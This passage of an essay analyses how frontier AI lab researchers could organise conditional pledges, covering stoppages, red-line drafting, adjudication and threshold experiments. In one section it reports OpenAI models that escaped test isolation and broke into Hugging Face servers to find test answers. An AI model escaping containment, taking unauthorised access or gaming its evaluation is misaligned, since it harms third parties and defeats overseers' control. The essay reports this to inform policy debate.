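When Google announced the Pentagon deal in late April, Liguori stopped working for the company by using sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned nearly six months later. This kept her employed while she decided what to do, but it put little pressure on Google because one engineer refusing work this way looks much like any other engineer on sick leave.

No frontier lab has yet faced an open joint stoppage, so the case for one rests on predictions about its effects. Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not afford strikes, though she did not think a strike was close. Her claim about strikes is plausible for the engineers who keep those services running, because customers might notice their absence within days. It is less plausible for the researchers in most pledge proposals, who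 work on models that the public will not see for months. A lab could lose them for several weeks without losing any revenue.

A long stoppage would still deprive the labs of a lot of work. If 1,000 of the hypothetical researchers stop for three months, the labs lose 250 person-years of work. If the same 1,000 resign and the labs need six months to fill each post, the loss is 500 person-years, plus the time new hires take to learn the job. On those assumptions, the stoppage does half the damage, probably with well under half the personal sacrifice. But a stoppage with a known end is easier to plan around, because managers can postpone the experiments that need the missing people and do other work first.

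Striking in large numbers also gives employees some protection. When Google fired 50 protesters in 2024, it could easily manage without them. A lab that fired 200 of its 400 researchers over a three-month strike would turn a temporary loss into a lasting one. Signers could not count on this protection, since a company might fire a few organisers and take everyone else back.

### Refusing a named project

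The clearest success for refusing work came at Google in 2018. A group of engineers in its cloud division, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, declined to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported the refusal that June. One of its sources said that Urs Hölzle, then Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, but another said that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope.

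A handful of people got more out of Google than the 600 who petitioned it over the Pentagon deal in 2026, and they did it without quitting. They had influence because Google needed people like them to build one particular thing it wanted. But the effect didn't last. Google later built air-gapped cloud systems, and in 2024 it gained approval to run one for secret and top-secret US government work.

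Employees can refuse work only if their employer asks them to do it. Liguori had no military task to refuse. Her job was to make electricity grids more efficient, which she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". Suppose a lab has 400 researchers, 60 of whom work on a disputed project, and all 400 pledge to refuse that work. The other 340 sacrifice nothing, and the lab loses no labour from them, unless managers try to move them onto the project. An organiser who counted all 400 signatures equally would badly overstate the pledge's strength.

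The project also has to be separable from the rest of the job, as a military contract or a single product usually is. "Advancing capabilities" is most of what many frontier researchers do, so refusing it means stopping most of their work while on full pay, which an employer is unlikely to tolerate for long. The contractual right to refuse that DeepMind's London staff are seeking would remove much of the risk for individuals.

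### Speaking out together

A joint statement requires the least sacrifice from most signers, but companies can easily ignore it. Breese writes that the petition against the Pentagon deal was ignored. There is better evidence that the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development had some effect. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signers at frontier labs and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns. However, the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into real computer systems, which would have been reason enough to take those steps. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

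For some people, the legal risk is greater than the risk to their job. Liguori told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that being sued was different. According to her own research, no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause. Anthropic used to put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. In a statement posted on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, the company said it was removing those terms and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Employees in different places may therefore face quite different risks in signing the same text, and an organiser would need legal advice in each country before asking anyone to sign.

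Speaking up only inside the company is safer, but the employer controls the channels. When Liguori posted links to news articles about Google's Israeli contract, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy on aggressive language, and a senior manager turned down her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, publicly supported Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy former employee, and Nolan says it set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones.

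That suggests a pledge could be useful if it has a few signers resign and others publicly confirm what those who resign say. Employees can also use a statement to threaten stronger action, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they signed a letter threatening to leave.

### The SURA dispute

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people concerned about AI, started a long argument about whether worried people should be at the labs at all. His essay was called *Against SURA*, and SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which covers companies, employees and countries that take alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want) seriously. Under SURA, such companies must stop even if they expect the race to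 go on without them. Their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Countries should restrict AI even if others do not.

Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin describes this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that care about alignment build as large a lead as they can. Shortly before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. The plan depends on worried people holding senior positions at the leading companies. If they all quit, the lead may pass to companies that care less. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA also makes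 the global pause less likely.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion on economic grounds. He argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead. If the leaders stopped now, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and companies would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, although he says his views are independent of the company.

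Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, begins by arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to carry on. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail, that the fallback matters, and that SURA would damage the fallback if everyone carried it out. But he expects a reasonable amount of quitting to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure, and he considers it obvious that people who leave major labs and raise the alarm have an effect. Coxon's case is better evidence that this draws attention than that it gets results, since Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed with Coxon and carried on.

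Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He thinks it amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. He cites Alexander's own older writing, which praised methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He argues that any group that feels sure of its own virtue could adopt a plan to get ahead of everyone else. Buterin says he holds these views with medium confidence.

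*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he does favour bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab halts its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and product work. If this doesn't lead other labs to pause, the lab resumes training.

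### What a joint condition would change

The dispute is mostly about people and companies that stop alone, so how it applies to a conditional pledge has to be inferred. Alexander's main worry is that the careful will stop while the careless continue. Requiring a minimum number of signers at every lab, as in the May 2026 proposal, deals with much of that. A pledge that pools all signatures doesn't, because the 1,000 signatures could come from everyone at the two invented labs where staff are most worried and half the staff at a third, leaving the other two labs fully staffed and in the lead.

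A condition covering every lab still wouldn't fully answer Alexander. If half the researchers at each of the five labs resigned, the labs might keep their relative positions, but each would have lost its most worried half. The fallback plan would then depend on the people least inclined to carry it out. Someone persuaded by Alexander could more easily sign a pledge to stop work for three months, or to refuse capabilities work and do safety research instead, than a pledge to resign.

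Mowshowitz's position is an imperfect fit for a joint pledge. He defends a few more resignations, while a triggered pledge would remove hundreds of people at once, which is closer to the full-scale version he admits could do harm. However, a walkout at all the labs would also slow the careless ones. His moral argument also counts against waiting. If it is wrong to keep building, it is still wrong during the year an organiser spends collecting signatures, and people who sign in secret raise no alarm in the meantime. If Coxon had signed a pledge in September and waited for the threshold, nobody would have read his posts. To avoid discouraging people like him, an organiser could let signers resign early and still count them towards the total.

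Buterin's argument supports terms that staff at any lab could accept, whichever company they think is the most responsible. He has said he sympathises with Chinese labs that release their models openly, so he would presumably want the pledge to include their researchers. A pledge designed to slow some labs while a favoured one pulled ahead would repeat what he dislikes about Plan C.

Irving also argues that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause isn't simply easier than getting them to pause, because they must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which they seldom do. A participation trigger avoids some of the ambiguity, since an organiser can count signatures, but the count doesn't show whether people at other labs have kept their word. Resignations are fairly easy to confirm from outside, but they permanently remove worried people from the labs. Stoppages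 and refusals keep those people in place, but a researcher at one lab would struggle to find out whether colleagues at another had stopped or refused work.

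## Writing the red line and deciding whether it has been crossed

Signers of a red-line pledge need to recognise the moment to act. If the wording leaves room for doubt, each of them has to settle it alone, with pay and shares at stake, and some will walk out while others stay at their desks. Drafters can prevent much of this by giving the line five parts:

- An event that people can observe, such as a product release, a signed contract or a change in a published policy.
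- A source of evidence that signers may lawfully use. Lab staff usually owe their employer confidentiality, so a line that only a leaked document can confirm may expose them to a lawsuit.
- A date or time window, so that signers know whether past conduct counts and when the promise lapses.
- A named adjudicator.
- A rule for unclear cases, so that doubt leads to a known result.

### Turning "reckless" into a testable line

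Suppose 100 researchers at one of the five invented labs promise to stop work for three months "if the company acts recklessly". They would probably all agree with that wording but disagree, in nearly every case, about whether the company had been reckless. One may think that training any larger model is reckless, so the stoppage is already due, while another may not call the company reckless until there is an accident.

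The drafters first look for an event. They worry most that the lab will release models it hasn't checked, so they write "if the company releases a model without adequate safety testing". But "adequate" is no easier to apply than "recklessly". The company either publishes or doesn't publish the results of its tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, so they write that into the condition instead.

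Next they decide that only the company's website and public statements count as evidence. This has a real drawback, because it excludes an internal memo in which someone admits that nobody ran the tests. But the company could sue a signer who passed that memo around, and cautious people are unlikely to sign a pledge that depends on someone taking that risk.

The drafters limit the promise to 2027 and give the company 14 days after a release to publish, since otherwise a report that came out one afternoon late would send 100 people home. They name three outsiders to decide and set them a deadline. That leaves cases nobody foresaw, like a "preview" sold to a few hundred customers. The drafters let doubt count as a crossing, because a mistaken three-month stoppage does limited harm. If signers were promising to resign, the opposite rule might be wiser. The result reads:

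> I will stop work for three months if, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, the company sells access to a model it describes as its most capable and does not publish the results of its biological-weapons tests within 14 days. The three people listed below will decide by majority, from public sources only, within ten days of a request by any five signers. Cases they find unclear count as crossings.

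The new line is testable but narrow. A lab could satisfy it with a two-page report, or be reckless in ways unrelated to biology without crossing it. The drafters could add more lines, but each addition gives someone a reason not to sign.

### Borrowing a company's own red line

Drafters could save some of this work by adopting a red line the company has set for itself. Since 2023 several labs have published if-then commitments, in which they promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through an example in which the capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

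The most convincing test would be to give novices the model and some equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails those is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show whether it is close. A company can therefore leave itself a buffer by acting as soon as the tests suggest the tripwire is near.

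Anthropic ran into this difficulty. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

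Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and future safeguards that a single company might be unable to build. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

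While the old policy was in force, Anthropic resolved doubtful cases by adopting the stricter safeguards, which was a manageable burden. A company or a signer can treat a doubtful case as a crossing when the required action is easy to take, but will find it much harder when the action is a long pause or a resignation. A pledge could allow for this by requiring a short stoppage in a doubtful case and resignation only in a clear one.

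An employee who had promised to resign if Anthropic broke its policy would not have had to leave in February, because the company changed the policy instead of breaking it. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions of the policy, four of them that year. Drafters who borrow a company's red line should therefore copy its text as of a specific date into the pledge. They could also make withdrawal of the line a separate trigger. A withdrawal is public and dated, and can be confirmed without testing a model, although people could still disagree about whether a smaller edit had weakened the commitment.

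### The dispute over OpenAI's "critical" level

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped from the systems meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. The highest level of danger in OpenAI's if-then policy, the Preparedness Framework, is "critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified good enough safeguards.

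Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked outsiders whether the models had reached OpenAI's threshold. The general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it looked "awfully like" they had. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading they had, but pointed out that OpenAI's definition called for exploits "of all severity levels". That might require a flaw that gives control over the core of an operating system, and it wasn't clear that the models had used one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question but promised a technical report.

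OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had gained full "root" access to one Hugging Face server, which bears on severity. But the company did not say there whether the model mainly responsible was critical. The closest it came was saying that its forthcoming Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". It had also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

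Someone who had promised to resign if OpenAI reached the critical level without halting development would thus have had to decide whether the model was critical and whether a partial pause counted as a halt, both of which were arguable. The evidence would also have come late. The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and the full account came 46 days after the break-in. A pledge's time limit should probably start when the evidence is published, because otherwise the pledge could expire before signers could know it had been triggered.

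OpenAI had read its framework in its own favour before. In February the Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required at the "high" risk level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered the wording ambiguous. OpenAI may have read the framework honestly, but a company that writes a red line, interprets it and faces the consequences of crossing it has a strong incentive to interpret it leniently.

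A company can also tie its line to what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, then changed its framework so it would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival already had. If employees used that line in their pledge, whether the pledge applied would depend on what the least careful lab had released.

### The Google deal and Turner's definitions

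In 2018, DeepMind's founders signed a pledge not to take part in developing autonomous weapons. Whether Google's Pentagon deal broke that promise depends on what "taking part" means. Google supplies general-purpose models and isn't building a weapon, but the Pentagon might put those models into a system that selects targets. The pledge named no one to judge such cases and included no rule for deciding them, so each signer could choose a convenient answer. When Turner explained why he left, he asked how someone who had signed the pledge could remain at Google DeepMind. By his account, Demis Hassabis, one of the founders and now its chief executive, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

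Employees can't easily check what such a contract permits. Much of the reporting suggests that Pentagon AI deals use agreements outside the standard federal procurement rules, so the parties must negotiate their own protections. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, no one can judge whether red lines in these deals are enforceable without knowing which type of contract applies. If a pledge depended on how the Pentagon uses a model, signers would need secret evidence to tell whether the line had been crossed, but they could probably learn from news reports that their employer had accepted an "any lawful use" clause.

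Turner tried to do better than the 2018 pledge in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, the document he wrote while trying to stop the deal. He assumed that Google's cloud division would push contracts through any loophole. His first standard bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. His second bars the use of bulk data to profile people whom nobody has individually identified for investigation. Much of the remaining text closes off excuses:

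| Possible excuse | Turner's answer |
|---|---|
| The company supplies only one component | The standard covers AI that materially contributes to selecting or attacking targets |
| A human approves every strike | Approval doesn't count if recommendations come too fast, or in too great a volume, for real evaluation |
| The company didn't know | It counts as knowing if the facts would have led a reasonable person to inquire and it failed to do so |
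| The agency doesn't call it "collecting" data | Any process that brings people's data into the system counts |
| The targeting standard doesn't clearly cover the case | Ambiguous cases count as covered |

The second row addresses a weakness in a phrase like "without human oversight", which appeared in the red lines that Google and OpenAI staff backed in their early 2026 letter. An official who clicks "approve" every few seconds is arguably overseeing the system, so a red line worded this way may not cover it.

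Turner left the meaning of "appropriate" to a review body of seven: four people from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments and one independent expert. They would weigh factors such as the time available for each decision, without fixed limits. They would have ten business days to review a sensitive contract before the company signed it, with one possible extension of ten days. They couldn't block anything, but if the chief executive overrode their findings, a yearly report to all AI employees would show how many times.

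An override count of one or more would be an unusually clear trigger for a pledge. But employees might wait most of a year for the report, and they might not be free to show it to an outside panel. Nobody knows whether a determined sales team could get around the framework's definitions.

### Who decides

The simplest arrangement lets each signer decide whether the company has crossed the line. It is quick, and people can use what they know from work without passing it to anyone. But if 60 of the 100 signers in the invented example think it has and 40 don't, only 60 stop work, and nobody can tell which of the other 40 honestly doubt it and which have lost their nerve. When the pledged action is a resignation that costs $300,000, a signer who concludes that the company hasn't crossed the line keeps that money.

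A vote of signers weakens that temptation. If there are 101 signers and each of the other 100 is equally likely to vote yes or no, one person's vote decides the result about 8 per cent of the time. Voting no to protect oneself is then worth about $24,000 on average, and the result binds everyone. However, organisers would have to run a ballot among people whose names they had promised to protect. Turnout might be poor, and people loyal to management could sign the pledge just to vote no.

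Outside panellists don depend on the lab for a salary, but they see only public information. In the July dispute, even a critic inclined to think that OpenAI had crossed its line couldn't tell whether the exploits were severe enough. The choice of panellists also matters, because management could easily dismiss a verdict from three prominent critics of AI companies, and staff might not trust a panel of three people friendly to the industry.

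An evaluator with access to the lab can see much more. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the July incident separately and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI. It was about the models' misaligned behaviour rather than whether OpenAI had reached its critical level, so organisers can't assume an evaluator will answer the question in their pledge. Evaluators also depend on the company for access and might refuse to issue a ruling that could lead half its researchers to leave. Anthropic's new policy provides for expert reviewers who see its risk reports with few or no redactions, but Anthropic appoints them. The policy requires a review only in certain circumstances, and none of Anthropic's models needed one when it took effect.

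The company's own declaration is the easiest evidence to use, because it is public and management can hardly dispute it, but management chooses whether to make one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of red line, but crossing it means a change of belief, which only the people who hold that belief can report.

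A pledge can combine adjudicators so that the company can't block a decision by staying silent. If the company declares that it has reached the red line, the line counts as crossed. If it fails to answer a written question within, say, 30 days, the panel decides from public evidence. Had OpenAI staff signed such a pledge, the company's non-answer in July would have started the 30-day period.

### Experiments on uncertain danger points

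Even a well-drafted line rests on a guess about where the danger begins. Economists have studied how such uncertainty affects cooperation, mostly in the context of climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

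When members knew that their group had to contribute 150 chips, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when members knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group avoided the loss. Those groups pledged about 158 chips on average but contributed only 77.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. Their theory predicts a sharp break in the incentive to contribute when the range is about 15.8 chips wide. Suppose a group is on course to reach the top of the range, where it would be completely safe. A student who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05 payment. If the range is ten chips wide, holding back adds a 10 per cent chance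 of losing €15, an average cost of €1.50, so the student is better off contributing. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost falls to €0.75, so the student is better off holding back.

| Chips needed | Average cost of holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
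| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those sessions and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether groups that start out uncertain about a threshold cooperate more once they get clearer information about where it lies. In the experiment, 240 people in Australia played ten rounds in groups of six. The threshold could initially be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower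 range improved cooperation, and not reliably.

Lab researchers are like the students who faced the widest range. They don't know which model will be the first truly dangerous one, so each can hope that the next is still safe. The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging, since it suggests that signers needn't agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

Drafters can't remove the scientific uncertainty, but they can pick a definite line well short of the likely danger and ask people to respond to that. The experiments don't show that this would work, because the students who knew the threshold cooperated to avoid an automatic €15 loss, and researchers who ignore a written line face no automatic penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is uncertain, agreements need some other means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects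 the ozone layer.

### Irving's argument about ambiguous evidence

Irving objects to conditional pauses because companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. This objection concerns a different uncertainty, about what other companies will do. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a fallback plan that would require careful companies to estimate how far their rivals were behind them and judge whether their partners had really stopped.

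Part of this also applies to employees. If their red line concerns their own employer, they don't have to guess about rivals. Individuals also sometimes act on evidence that would never lead a company to act, as Coxon did. But a pledge needs a hundred people to reach the same conclusion at about the same time, and they have no chief executive or board to reach it for them. They therefore need an adjudicator whose decision they accept in advance more than a company does.

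Irving also thinks a company can pause more easily on its own terms than under a general agreement, because it can define the pause by its existing teams and projects. Drafters could likewise write a separate line for each lab, using that lab's own policies and model names, so that staff could more easily tell when their employer had crossed it. But some lines would be stricter than others, and if the most careful lab had the strictest line, its researchers would stop first while those at less careful labs carried on.

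## Setting the number of signers and who may sign

A pledge that takes effect once enough people sign can fail because its threshold is too high or too low. Suppose 900 of the 2,000 researchers at the five invented labs would stop work for three months if enough others did. Of these, 100 would stop if at least 200 people in total did, 300 would stop only if at least 400 did, and 500 would stop only if at least 1,000 did.

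If the organiser sets the threshold at 1,000, all 900 can sign without fear, but the pledge falls 100 short. If the organiser sets it at 200, only the first 100 sign, because the others don't want to end up in such a small walkout. At 400, exactly 400 people sign and the walkout happens. An organiser could find that number only by luck or by asking people. The survey that *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* recommends would be more useful if it asked people not only whether they would sign but also how many colleagues they would want with them.

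A lower threshold is usually easier to reach, but a small walkout may achieve little. Fifty people are 2.5 per cent of the 2,000 researchers in the invented example, and Google fired that many protesters in 2024 and carried on. A walkout of 1,000 would be much harder to ignore or punish, but the signers might spend years waiting for it while building the models that worry them.

### What to count

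The organiser also has to decide which signatures count towards the total. There are at least five ways to do it:

| What the pledge counts | Example | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 200 signers at one lab | Anyone can understand it | It means less as the lab grows |
| Share of staff | Half of one lab's researchers | It keeps up with hiring | Outsiders may not know how many researchers there are |
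| People in critical roles | 15 of the 30 people who run a lab's largest training runs | A few people can stop a lot of work | Managers can easily guess who they are |
| Pooled total | 1,000 signers across the five labs | No single lab can block it | Some labs may lose nobody |
| Minimum at every lab | 100 signers at each of the five | Every lab loses some staff | The least willing lab can block it |

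If a lab grows from 400 researchers to 600, 200 signers go from being half of its researchers to a third. A pledge that requires half would then need 300 signers. This keeps the walkout's effect roughly constant, but it means a hiring spree could put the target further out of reach. The company could also change the number required by giving people new job titles. Using the number of researchers on a fixed date would prevent that, but the number would become outdated.

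Counting critical roles makes sense if some people are much harder to replace than others, as the Google engineers who refused to build an air gap in 2018 seem to have been. But an organiser would need inside knowledge to list the roles, and would have to revise the list as projects changed. The company could respond by training replacements or offering the 30 people large bonuses to stay.

Requiring a minimum at every lab makes a pledge more likely to fail. If each of the five labs independently has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its minimum, the chance that all five do is 7.8 per cent. For seven labs, the number on the May 2026 list, it falls to 2.8 per cent. If the pledge instead requires any three of the five labs to reach their minimums, its chance of success is 68.3 per cent.

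The labs wouldn't really be independent. Their researchers read the same news, know one another and move between companies, so a resignation like Jacob Coxon's could bring in signatures at every lab at once. In the extreme case, where the labs always succeed or fail together, the chance that all five reach their minimums is 60 per cent, and so is the chance that at least three do. Shared influences therefore make the five-lab condition much more likely to be met than the 7.8 per cent calculated for independent labs, and the three-lab condition a little less likely than the 68.3 per cent calculated on the same basis.

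The labs wouldn't be equally willing either. Suppose four labs each have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the fifth has only a 10 per cent chance, and their results are again independent. At least three would then succeed 83.5 per cent of the time, but all five would succeed only 4.1 per cent of the time, mostly because of the fifth lab.

There is some experimental evidence against giving everyone a veto. In *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, Reischmann (2015) reviews earlier laboratory work on shared projects and notes that people seem to contribute less overall when the outcome needs unanimous acceptance. Individuals held those vetoes, not companies, so the comparison is loose.

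A pledge can also combine these conditions. It might require 1,000 signatures in total, including at least 100 each from four of the five labs. One reluctant lab could no longer block the walkout, and the signatures couldn't all come from two or three labs. However, the fifth lab might keep its entire staff, and signers might refuse those terms if they thought that lab was the most reckless of the five.

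### Granovetter's crowds

Small differences in how many others people need to see act before they join in can change what a whole group does. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

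Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

He thought strikes could work the same way, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Lab researchers probably differ in a similar way. Those on H-1B visas would have to find a new sponsor within 60 days of losing their jobs, as the May 2026 proposal points out, while a citizen with vested shares could take a year off.

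The average threshold can be a poor guide to how many people will act. In another of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve centred on 25. If most thresholds are close to that average, no more than about six people riot. Once the thresholds' standard deviation, a measure of their spread, passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. So if a survey found that the average researcher would join a walkout of 25 colleagues, an organiser still wouldn't know whether a walkout would spread.

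Chance also affects how many people join in. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of those crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and in another 14 per cent exactly one person would riot. Two labs whose staff hold the same range of views could likewise have walkouts of very different sizes.

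Real groups may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome depend less on exactly who is in the group. Presumably, someone who joins slightly earlier than expected can prompt others to join who would otherwise have kept waiting.

A conditional pledge removes the need for anyone to go first. In Granovetter's second crowd, all 100 people would be content to riot if the other 99 did, but the riot never spreads to all of them. If each had privately told someone they trusted how many others would have to riot before they joined, that person could have told all 100 to go ahead.

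### Letting signers name their own number

A pledge can work this way if each signer states how many participants they require, including themselves. The organiser then finds the largest number n for which at least n signers require n or fewer. Those signers act, and everyone else carries on working. In the example of the 900 willing researchers, this rule would select the 400 without the organiser having to guess the threshold.

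Suppose ten people require 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 12. Nine of them require 9 or fewer, so nine act. The tenth wants 12 people and can't get them from a group of ten. If one of the two people who require 2 then withdraws, nobody acts:

| Possible total (n) | People who require n or fewer | The same count after one person who requires 2 withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
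| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |

The original group had exactly enough willing people for a walkout of nine. The same was true of every smaller total that would have worked, so that one withdrawal leaves every total one person short. If the person who requires 9 had withdrawn instead, the other eight would still have acted.

The pledge therefore depends most on its least demanding signers, who may also be the most likely to lose patience and resign alone. An organiser who keeps counting people after they resign would avoid losing the other signers too. Adding signers would also help. If an eleventh person joined the original ten and also required 2, ten people would act, and at least nine would still act if any one of the eleven withdrew.

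Reischmann tested the rule on 195 people, mainly students, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and either kept them or gave them all to a common project. Each gift paid 6 points to every member of the group, including the giver. Someone who gave alone lost 4 points, but if two people gave, each gained 2. In some groups, players simply chose whether to give. In others, players named how many other members had to give before they would, and a computer found the largest set of gifts that met everyone's condition.

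In one version, all the players benefited from the project and knew that the others did too. In the other, each player had a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing from it, and players knew only their own position. The table shows how often people who stood to benefit gave in the last ten rounds:

| Version | Players simply chose | Players set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 60% | 93% |
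| Some may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) also report significantly higher contributions when players could set conditions. They found that whenever a group settled into a stable pattern, no player could have done better without another doing worse.

Players didn't always protect themselves well. If four people are giving and one of them lowers their condition to only one other person giving, two of the others can stop while that person still has to pay. According to Reischmann, a sensible player would avoid such choices in the long run, but only 41 per cent of choices in the first version and 53 per cent in the second passed his full test of sensible play.

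These results are encouraging, but the conditions made little difference in the early rounds. A walkout happens once, so the early rounds may be a better guide to it than the last ten. Lab researchers could revise their numbers while signatures came in, which would give them some practice, but they wouldn't see the consequences of a bad choice until the walkout. In the version where some players might not benefit, giving also fell sharply near the end. Reischmann thinks some players made the arrangement collapse by trying to free ride on cooperating groups. Lab researchers could do the same by raising their numbers just before a deadline.

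Naming a number also gives people a respectable way to avoid acting. Someone willing to join 200 colleagues can write 1,000 and hope the others act without them. A single total leaves out which labs the signers should come from. A researcher who worries about one particular rival would need to state a second number for that lab, and the organiser would have to find the largest group that satisfied both.

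### Safety staff, managers and contractors

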